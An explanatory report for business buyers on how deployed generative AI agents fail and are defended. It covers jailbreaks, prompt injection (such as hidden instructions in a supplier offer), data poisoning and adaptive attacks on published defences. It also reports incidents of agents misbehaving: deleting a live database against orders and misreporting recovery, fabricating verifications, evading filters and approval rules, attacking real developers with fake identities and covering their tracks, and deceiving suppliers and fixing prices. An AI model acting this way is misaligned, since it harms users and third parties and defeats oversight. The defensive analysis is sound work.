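# Security and robustness of deployed generative AI systems: how they fail, what protects them, and what buyers should require

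## How a generative AI system is built and where it can go wrong

A generative AI system is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. Most of the systems that businesses buy are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Early chatbots only answered questions. Many current systems are agents, which use tools and take actions such as searching a company's files, sending email or changing records. An agent that produces a bad answer may also act on it, for example by emailing it to a customer before anyone has checked it. Security is a system's ability to withstand people who try to turn it against its users or owner. Robustness is its ability to keep working properly when the input is unusual or hostile.

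A generative AI system usually involves several organisations. The model developer trains the underlying model. The vendor sells the finished system and may also be the model developer. The buyer is the business that deploys the system for its staff or customers.

A hypothetical manufacturer buys an AI purchasing assistant. Suppliers email their offers as attachments. The assistant reads them, searches the archive of past contracts for comparable prices and terms, writes a comparison for the purchasing staff and emails suppliers with questions. The case is plausible. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, uses a procurement agent with access to finance systems, email and contracts as one of its warning examples.

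### From a request to an email

Suppose a purchasing clerk asks the assistant to compare three offers for steel brackets and to find out whether the cheapest supplier can deliver by March. The harness, the software around the model, combines this request with descriptions of the available tools and standing instructions known as the system prompt, then sends the combined text to the model. The system prompt is written in ordinary prose, and here it might include instructions to compare price, delivery and warranty, and never to promise an order.

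The model answers with more text, and the harness recognises some of it, by its format, as a request to use a tool, here to search the archive for earlier bracket contracts. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the model developer Anthropic, the model emits the structured request, and the harness validates it, checks permissions, runs the tool and stores a transcript (*CAGE*, 2026). After the search, the harness adds the results to the text and calls the model again. Engineers call this use of retrieved documents retrieval-augmented generation. The cycle repeats until the model has finished the comparison and requests the email tool.

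To send an email, the model writes a request, which other software carries out or declines. An instruction in the system prompt, such as "never promise an order", is therefore very different from a rule in the harness that blocks email to unknown addresses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes standing instructions, which are text that the model sees, from mandatory checks, which need a control outside the model's discretion.

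Permissions and sandboxes both limit what an agent can do. Permissions determine which actions the harness carries out automatically, which ones wait for a person's approval and which it refuses. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes how a user of the company's products can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. A sandbox limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. Gertler and colleagues treat the two as separate controls because either can fail while the other works. For example, if the purchasing assistant's sandbox correctly restricts it to the archive and the company's mail server, the assistant can still mail the whole archive to a competitor if its permissions wrongly allow that. A vendor who advertises a single "security layer" has not told the buyer which of these failures it protects against.

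Many systems also have safeguard classifiers, separate models that inspect inputs, outputs or actions and block those they judge dangerous. These judgements are statistical, so someone has to choose how cautious a classifier should be. Anthropic describes this choice as a safety margin. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more innocent ones, and the company set it wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Because classifiers are separable from the model they guard, the same model can be released with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two releases with different levels of safeguards. A buyer therefore can't infer a system's safeguards from the name of its underlying model alone.

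The harness also matters a good deal. On a set of 50 programming tasks that Gertler and colleagues cite, the same model solved 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also report that, in a preliminary test by OpenAI, its models' tendency to break into computers outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with the harness and system prompt of a finished product. That figure comes from the developer and applies to one test, so it isn't a general multiplier, but it is still a strong reason to judge the model and harness together.

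### Who controls which part

| Part | In the purchasing assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads offers, writes comparisons and requests tools | Model developer |
| System prompt | What to compare, what never to promise | Vendor; the buyer often adds its own rules |
| Retrieved documents | New offers and past contracts | Suppliers write the offers; the buyer decides what enters the archive |
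| Tools | Archive search, email | Vendor or other software firms; the buyer connects them |
| Harness | Runs the cycle and keeps the log | Vendor |
| Permissions and sandbox | Searching is automatic, email to a new address waits for approval | Vendor builds the controls; the buyer sets them |
| Safeguard classifiers | Check incoming offers and outgoing email | Model developer or vendor |

The division of responsibility varies by contract. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a paper from an industry body of large AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility. It assigns model training and defences against injected instructions to the developer, and access limits, sandboxing and monitoring to the organisation that deploys the agent. This split can leave gaps. For example, a buyer cannot turn on a setting that restricts email to known suppliers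 if the vendor never built it, and has to know the setting exists if the vendor built it but left it off.

Someone with a contract or a reputation at stake controls every part in the table except the retrieved documents. The text of an offer comes from whoever sent it, and it goes into the same model that can request that an email be sent.

Buyers can probably reduce risk most by controlling what the system can access. The Frontier Model Forum observes that models and harnesses fail in ways that are hard to predict, but that conventional controls on tools and data can limit in advance how far the damage spreads. The same successful attack might spoil one comparison or empty the archive, depending on the access settings the buyer chose at the start.

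### Ordinary use, foreseeable misuse and attack

A system can cause harm without an attacker. The clerk might ask for a comparison, as the vendor intended, and the assistant might mistake a price per hundred brackets for a price per bracket. An assistant can also take harmful actions in ordinary use. One in Australia altered a gym-booking system to get its user a class, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that it took another customer off the waiting list.

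Foreseeable error or misuse occurs when people depart from the intended use in ways that could have been expected. For example, the clerk pastes a personnel file into the request, relies on the assistant to say whether a contract clause is lawful, or approves forty emails in a row without reading them. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act makes this distinction in law. A system's "intended purpose" is the use that its provider specifies, including in promotional and sales materials as well as the manual. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose which may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A vendor that advertises its assistant as able to negotiate with suppliers will therefore find it hard to treat negotiation as misuse.

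Reliability figures from ordinary use are a poor guide to how a system will perform under deliberate attack. An assistant that misreads one offer in a thousand is more accurate than most clerks, but an attacker who discovers which kind of offer it misreads will send that kind every time. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore doesn't show how well the system resists attacks.

### Five routes to failure

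NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines a jailbreak as input that a user gives to get round the restrictions on a model's output, so that the model provides help its developer meant it to refuse. Most of the field can recognise this definition. For example, an employee who wants a forged safety certificate might wrap the request in a fictional story and rephrase it until the purchasing assistant complies. The attacker is the user, and the likely victim is whoever later trusts the certificate.

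Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets the system's own instructions. For example, the vendor may have used the system prompt to tell the model to keep other departments' contracts out of its answers. If a clerk types a counter-instruction and the model follows it, the clerk can read terms that the company meant to keep from the clerk's department.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the assistant will read, without using the assistant directly. For example, a supplier's offer could include an instruction, perhaps in white type on a white page, to rank that offer first and email the competing prices to an outside address. The clerk sees a normal PDF, but the model receives the hidden instruction in the same stream of text as the clerk's request and may act on it. This is the most worrying attack for a business whose system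 reads outsiders' documents, because the victim has done nothing unusual.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. If the vendor adjusts the model using the company's past supplier ratings, someone with write access to those ratings might plant a series of high ratings for one firm, and the finished model would favour it. A related attack is to add a false contract to the archive. NIST calls this "knowledge base poisoning" and classes it with indirect injection, because it works through documents the model uses and leaves the model unchanged. The buyer can delete a false contract, but removing a learned preference may require training the model again.

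The remaining route is through ordinary software flaws, which have little to do with language. The archive search might fail to check who is asking and return the board's confidential agreements to any clerk, or a defect in the PDF reader might let a malformed file run a program. A vendor can fix these flaws with an ordinary patch, but an agent can make them worse. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, an intruder compromises one low-risk tool, inherits the agent's excessive powers, and then changes contracts and approves payments under an identity that looks legitimate in the logs.

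Researchers define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" in different ways. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intentions are overridden. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, and in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a review of jailbreak research, count an injection as a jailbreak only if it breaks an explicit safety policy. They also separate an attack's point of entry from its objective, which is useful because one hidden sentence in an offer could be meant to distort a ranking, leak prices or stop the assistant working. In their experiments, a harmless final answer could conceal unsafe earlier steps. The clerk may get a normal-looking comparison after the assistant has already sent the prices to a competitor, and a test that checks only the final answer would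 wrongly conclude that the defence had worked.

### Putting a number on attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. If testers send the assistant 200 doctored offers and 10 of them cause a leak, the rate is 5%.

That figure assumes one attempt per offer. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are less independent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government testing centre CAISI, reports that five kinds of attack on an agent built on a 2024 model succeeded 57% of the time on average with a single attempt and 80% of the time when testers allowed 25. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would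 have been close to 100%. Presumably the attacks succeeded quickly on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others. The calculation above therefore shows why repeated attempts matter but predicts actual success rates poorly, so buyers need rates measured at several numbers of attempts.

They also need to know which protections were on and what the system was doing. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for one model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical screen, injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with extra safeguards on. Newer models do much better, but results now vary widely between models. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gave results from the testing firm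 Gray Swan in which injections succeeded within 15 attacks between 2.3% and 94.3% of the time, depending on the model.

The choice of attacks in a test matters as much as their number. A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular defence and revises the attack after seeing each result. When CAISI ran the strongest attack from a public collection against its 2024 agent, the attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and British colleagues then developed new attacks for that model on one set of office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. A low attack success rate on a static test is useful evidence that a system resists known attacks, but an attacker with money at stake will also try new ones.

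### What each kind of evidence can show

A laboratory test keeps conditions steady, so it can establish that one protection stops more of a given set of attacks than another, though NIST cautions that such evaluations may understate what attackers with more time, resources or luck would find. A design argument reasons from the structure of the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as untrusted and puts the limits at the point where a request becomes an action. If the checks cover every action and the rules are right, the protection holds whatever the model does. But people write the rules, and one coding agent's developers mistakenly let a network command that could carry data out run without approval. Competitions test systems against human ingenuity. In the contest behind CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*,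 more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and broke each of 13 models at least once, although Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that many of the successes in a large set may be the same attack repeated. Developers' reports can cover models and settings that outsiders rarely get to test, but Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that each company used its own methods for injection tests and that nobody independently verified them. An incident report proves that a failure can happen in a working business, but it can't show how often, because nobody knows how many attacks failed or went unnoticed. Surveys can show how common a practice or a reported problem is among the organisations that answer, but a manager who reports restricting agents' access may never have tried to get past the restriction.

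## Failures that need no attacker

Elections are a convenient test of everyday reliability because anyone can look up the right answer and the harm from a wrong one is obvious. In October 2026, the firm Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots real voter questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones.

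Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic objected that the testers had reached Claude partly through its application programming interface (API), the connection by which other software calls a model, where some key safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had found Claude's API answers comparable to those on the website. So the test doesn't prove that the API was less safe. The possibility that an API lacks some safeguards still matters to a buyer, because a vendor's product usually calls the model through one.

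Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 describes a clearer case. In testing, the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and it had weaknesses in child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with both by changing the system prompt of its consumer product, claude.ai. A vendor that uses the model through the API writes its own system prompt, so its customers presumably don't get these changes unless the vendor adds similar ones.

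The two routes also differ when a safeguard classifier blocks a request. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers and the user sees a notice. Through the main API, the request fails by default and returns a coded reason, and the vendor has to switch on or build the fallback. A buyer who tries a model on the consumer website has therefore tested a different product from the one the vendor sells.

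Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers across all its questions, but other election tests in 2026 produced much higher error rates. A study by the start-up Forum AI, covered in AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models. During Scotland's election, the think tank Demos asked five AI services 75 questions and found errors in 34.1% of responses, as Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports. Differences between models can hardly explain a gap that wide. The testers asked different questions and probably counted errors differently, so a vendor's quoted error rate is of little use to a buyer who can't see the questions.

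### The same request, put differently

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested chatbots for consistency during Hungary's 2026 election. It wrote five fictional voter profiles, one for each party with a national list, and submitted each profile repeatedly. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini sometimes gave materially different answers to the same profile, Digital Trends reports, and 96% of their responses included at least one party not on the ballot. ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition Tisza party in 90% of the tests that used a detailed Tisza-aligned profile. Weak handling of Hungarian and Tisza's rapid rise after 2024 may both have contributed, and the test can't separate their effects.

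In a small experiment, NPR journalists posed as three different New York voters and used identical prompts to ask five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. The journalists then said that the user was in a hurry and wanted a quick list, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini supplied one. A busy purchasing clerk might write the same thing without meaning to get round a rule, which is a reason to doubt that "never promise an order" will hold over a long series of emails if it exists only in the system prompt.

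Anthropic tested wording more systematically by asking its models about things that don't exist. It asked each question directly (does X exist?) and in a form that assumed X was real (how do people usually apply X?). A model passed only if it rejected the false premise both times. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than the newer, more capable Mythos 5. When the user proposed a wrong answer to a science or mathematics problem, Mythos 5 recovered the right answer more often than any of the Opus models. A buyer can't assume that a more capable model is more robust on both kinds of task.

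The same trade-off appears in factual recall. Without web search, Mythos 5 answered more hard questions correctly than Opus 4.8, but on three of four benchmarks it also gave more wrong answers, because Opus 4.8 declined to answer more often. A purchasing assistant that says it can't find the warranty terms is much better than one that invents them. A vendor who reports only the share of correct answers leaves out the share of wrong ones, which is the figure a buyer needs most.

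Models also invent material that the user forgot to supply. A clerk who uploads two offers and asks for a comparison of three could receive a table with three columns, one of them invented. Anthropic tests for this with 500 prompts that refer to something absent, such as a missing attachment, and 500 that call for a tool the model doesn't have. The company concluded from measurements of Mythos 5's internal activity that the model sometimes knowingly fabricates missing inputs.

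Anthropic states that the quality of its model's output varies by language. Results in English are therefore weak evidence of how well the model will work for a manufacturer whose suppliers write in Turkish or Polish.

Models become much less reliable in long conversations. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to 15 models one message at a time. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance averaged 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Most of the drop came from inconsistency between runs, and a smaller part from a loss of underlying ability. A model would settle on an answer too early and then fail to abandon it when later messages contradicted it. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the specialists who tested Mythos 5 on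 chemistry in 2026 still complained that it carried constraints poorly across long sessions. A clerk who has spent twenty messages correcting a comparison would probably do well to start again with one complete request.

Long inputs can also make a model's answers worse. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) asked 18 models questions about past conversations, giving them either the full history, about 113,000 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word), or only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. The models did better with the short version, so a model that can accept an entire contract archive may not use it well. The researchers worked at Chroma, which sells software for finding relevant passages, so the finding suits their employer, but any buyer can easily repeat the comparison with its own documents.

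### Code that runs and isn't safe

Many businesses now use AI to write software, and a program that does exactly what its user wanted can still contain a security flaw. Veracode's *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks, each of which a programmer could complete either securely or with a known type of flaw. When not asked for secure code, the models introduced a flaw 45% of the time, and more than 70% of the time in Java. Veracode sells tools that find such flaws and chose tasks where they were possible, so 45% is not the share of all AI-written code that is insecure.

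Models that write code also sometimes invent the names of packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public libraries. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the packages they named existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. When the team repeated a set of prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names appeared every time.

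Because the same invented names recur, an attacker can exploit the mistake by registering a common one and filling the package with malicious code. A modern coding agent will usually notice if a package doesn't exist, because the installation fails, but it succeeds if someone has registered the name.

Asking the agent to verify what it downloads is a weak remedy by itself. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5, Anthropic found a case where the model could not find a package's published checksum, a digital fingerprint that reveals tampering, and fabricated the verification.

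### Agents that do damage on their own

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and a similar number of companies. It then reported that he could not restore the data, although he later did. Lemkin published the exchanges as they happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that test databases would be separated from live ones, a protection that does not depend on the model following instructions.

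Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 gives a rare count of an agent's mistakes in daily work. The company used Claude to look for clear mistakes in 886 ordinary uses of a nearly final Mythos 5 by its own staff. The model stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 uses, reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't in 16, and worked around a block instead of stopping in nine. In one case, an employee asked it to rebuild a revenue report. The model said it had verified the result end to end, but it had never run the report, which failed as soon as the employee tried it.

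In another case, a proposed code change needed two approvals because an AI agent had written it. The agent tried to relabel the work as the employee's own, which would have reduced the requirement to one approval, but a permission check blocked the attempt.

The company tested for destructive actions in a separate experiment. It collected internal coding sessions in which Claude models had done something destructive without adequate authorisation, such as deleting files or altering live databases. It cut each record off just before the damage and had several models continue for up to eight actions in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 behaved destructively about as often as its predecessor Mythos Preview and more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to have wider effects, for example on shared databases instead of one person's files. The company flagged 1–2% of sessions. Even that low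 rate would matter to a business that runs thousands of sessions, but the experiment started from situations that had already gone wrong once, so the figure isn't a forecast for ordinary work.

Anthropic's routine monitoring found a much lower rate, with fewer than 0.01% of the model's individual responses getting round a restriction to reach the user's goal. The figures differ partly because a single session can contain hundreds of responses. In one case, a filter blocked commands containing the word "git", the name of a common programming tool, so the model stored the word under another name and used that. Buyers who rely on a list of forbidden words should expect similar workarounds.

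The most serious published case happened in July 2026 at a government laboratory, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was comparing two simulated computer networks that AI agents had to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

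In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project to complete its task. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed the episode only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The team shut everything down within an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting harm, though it said harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

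AISI ran this test with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards, to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Buyers therefore can't assume the same rate in an office. Mythos 5 is also available by invitation only (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*), while Fable 5, which businesses can buy, has classifiers meant to detect hacking.

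Those classifiers cover only part of the problem, because an agent can cause trouble without hacking anything. Andon Labs, an outside testing firm, put Fable 5 in charge of a simulated vending-machine business and told it that the least profitable agents would be shut down. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted lower prices. When competing against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price-fixing, and it did so after describing the practice in its reasoning as unethical and illegal. Anthropic reports that the safeguards never intervened. The model sometimes reasoned that no real people could be hurt in a simulation, so it might behave better with actual suppliers.

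But models can't reliably tell what is real. In a review of incidents that included Mythos 5 uploading a malicious package to the main public library for Python, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

The incident strengthens the case for limiting an agent's access in ordinary deployments. Many business agents have the same open internet connection as AISI's agents, a hard goal, and nobody watching each step. AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on the model staying within its boundaries voluntarily, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its own tests. Restricting a purchasing assistant to the contract archive and approved suppliers would prevent it from opening false accounts on a public website, though it could still deceive a supplier.

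### When the service itself changes

The underlying model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can change it, or the software around it, at any time. A system that a buyer tested carefully in March may be different by April.

Sometimes the change is an accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which produced worse answers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Another fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or put obvious errors into code.

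A buyer would have noticed the stray characters at once. The misrouting was harder to recognise because most users saw normal answers while a few had persistently bad ones. Once the system had sent a user to the wrong server, it tended to send that user's follow-up requests there too. The rate of misrouting also varied by cloud service, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

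Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September that engineers had identified the root causes, and the full explanation followed five days later. A buyer that ran a fixed set of its own test questions every day might have had evidence weeks earlier.

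The next episode, in spring 2026, came from the harness. As Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, the company made three changes to its coding agent:

| Period in 2026 | Change | What users would have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort, to cut waiting times | Faster but less capable answers |
| 26 March to 10 April | A fault repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
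| 16 to 20 April | A system prompt instruction to write less | Shorter messages and somewhat worse code |

The company had announced the lower reasoning effort inside the product. The deletion fault got past human and automated code reviews and several layers of testing, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. The instruction to write less had shown no ill effects in weeks of internal tests, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

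None of this affected the API, so a business that called the same models from its own software would have seen no change, even while its programmers complained about the tools they used.

The deletion fault probably also cost customers money. Claude Code normally stores earlier parts of a session so that it can reuse them cheaply, and the fault stopped this from working. Anthropic believes this is why users reported that their allowances were running out faster than expected, and it reset the limits for all subscribers. A sudden rise in consumption with no rise in work can therefore be an early sign of a fault, and one of the few that buyers can measure without judging the quality of answers.

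When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included measures to deliberately weaken the model's help for people building frontier language models, for example with the computing infrastructure used to train them. The original system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), disclosed that users would not see these measures. The model would still answer, but less effectively, because the system would alter the prompt or adjust the model itself. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

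The policy was public from the first day, in a 319-page document, but the company gave no sign when the measures had acted on a particular request. An affected buyer would have received a plausible but poor answer, with no way to tell it from an unintended failure. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers protested within hours and the company reversed course by the next day.

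The company explained, in a statement Willison (2026) reproduces, that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. The company called this the wrong trade-off and apologised. It would now send flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8 and give API users a reason for the refusal. Few businesses build frontier models, so the direct effect was small. The episode matters mainly because it showed that a developer was able and willing to weaken answers selectively without telling the customer.

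At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government had learned of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5, but Anthropic disputed that the finding justified a recall.

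Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. The calls succeeded until shortly before 10pm Eastern, when the API returned an error stating that the model was unavailable and recommending Opus 4.8. A purchasing assistant that relied on Fable 5 alone would have stopped working on a Friday night, less than five hours after the order. One that could switch to Opus 4.8 would have kept working, though with a weaker model, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. The contract should specify whether the switch happens automatically and who has tested the system on the substitute.

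Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the model on its own platforms that day and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Subscribers on several plans could use it within their normal allowance only until 7 July, after which they would need to pay with usage credits. The model also had a new classifier, which blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often than before. Customers who had tested Fable 5 in its first three days therefore had good reason to test it again.

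## Laboratory tests of prompts, training and filters

Indirect prompt injection works because a model cannot reliably tell instructions from information. Researchers have tried three main remedies: marking or repeating the trusted text, training the model on attacks, and screening documents with a detector. All three depend on a model making that distinction correctly, unlike limits that ordinary software enforces.

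Marking and repeating change only the text the model receives. In Spotlighting, the harness puts special markers around whatever a tool returns, such as the text of an offer, and the system prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. In prompt sandwiching, the harness repeats the clerk's request after each tool result, so that the real task is the last thing the model reads.

Training changes the model itself. Researchers generate many documents containing injected instructions and adjust the model until it continues the user's task despite them. They hope it will learn to ignore instructions in documents generally, not just recognise the examples.

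A detector is a small safeguard classifier that reads each tool result before the agent does and scores how much the text resembles an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness either drops the text or stops the task and asks a person. Detectors are popular because they need no change to the agent or its model, as Liu points out in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026).

### How AgentDojo scores an attack

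Many tests of these defences use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants the agent to send money to a different account.

The software fills the simulated bank with invented data and puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write and the agent will read it during its task. After the agent has run, one piece of code checks whether it completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, such as money reaching the attacker's account. The team chose fixed code over an AI judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

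AgentDojo reports the share of user tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the attack success rate. Buyers need the completion rate without attacks as much as the attack success rate, because an agent that refused all work would have an attack success rate of 0%.

The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations. In 2024, the supplied attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best agents. Adding a detector cut this to 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that sandwiching would probably fail against an attacker who wrote an injection with that defence in mind. They designed AgentDojo so that others could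 add such attacks, but many developers of defences tested only against the supplied ones.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Three used prompts, three used training, four were detectors and two relied on a secret. One of the last two, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from a document it read, not from the user.

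The team searched for attacks using four methods. Each repeated the same loop of proposing text, seeing how the defended system responded, and revising the most promising attempts.

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording would push it towards the attacker's goal. The team found them unreliable on text and used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that get closer to success.
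- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of attacks and has one language model rewrite the better ones while another scores the results.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran.

The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the three trained defences, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, failed in every case. The third, Meta SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search-based attack succeeded 96% of the time.

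Static attacks on Spotlighting and sandwiching had success rates as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On an ordinary model, the two defences did little even against static attacks. The table gives AgentDojo results for two models of the time.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: user tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search |
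|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| MELON (secret second run) | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. A buyer who saw only the static results would not have known the model was vulnerable. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defence. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, and it completed nearly twice as many of the user's tasks.

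Many successful attacks contained nothing obviously hostile. A common technique was to present the attacker's step as a routine requirement of the user's task, such as a company policy on logging changes. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much against this, because the attacker's step looks like part of carrying out that request. A detector that flagged such text would also flag many genuine policies.

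The contestants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the people, since hundreds of them may have tried a scenario that the search attempted once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Most submissions failed on some models. In the Spotlighting challenge, 43.7% worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash and fewer than 1% against GPT-5 Mini, but both models count as beaten because an attacker needs only one success.

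The team tested each defence by itself, but a commercial product may combine several. They report that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors, but they give no success rate. The defences faced different tests, so the results can't be used to rank them. In StruQ's test, for example, the attacker had to make the model print a fixed phrase, which is much easier than making an agent transfer a file.

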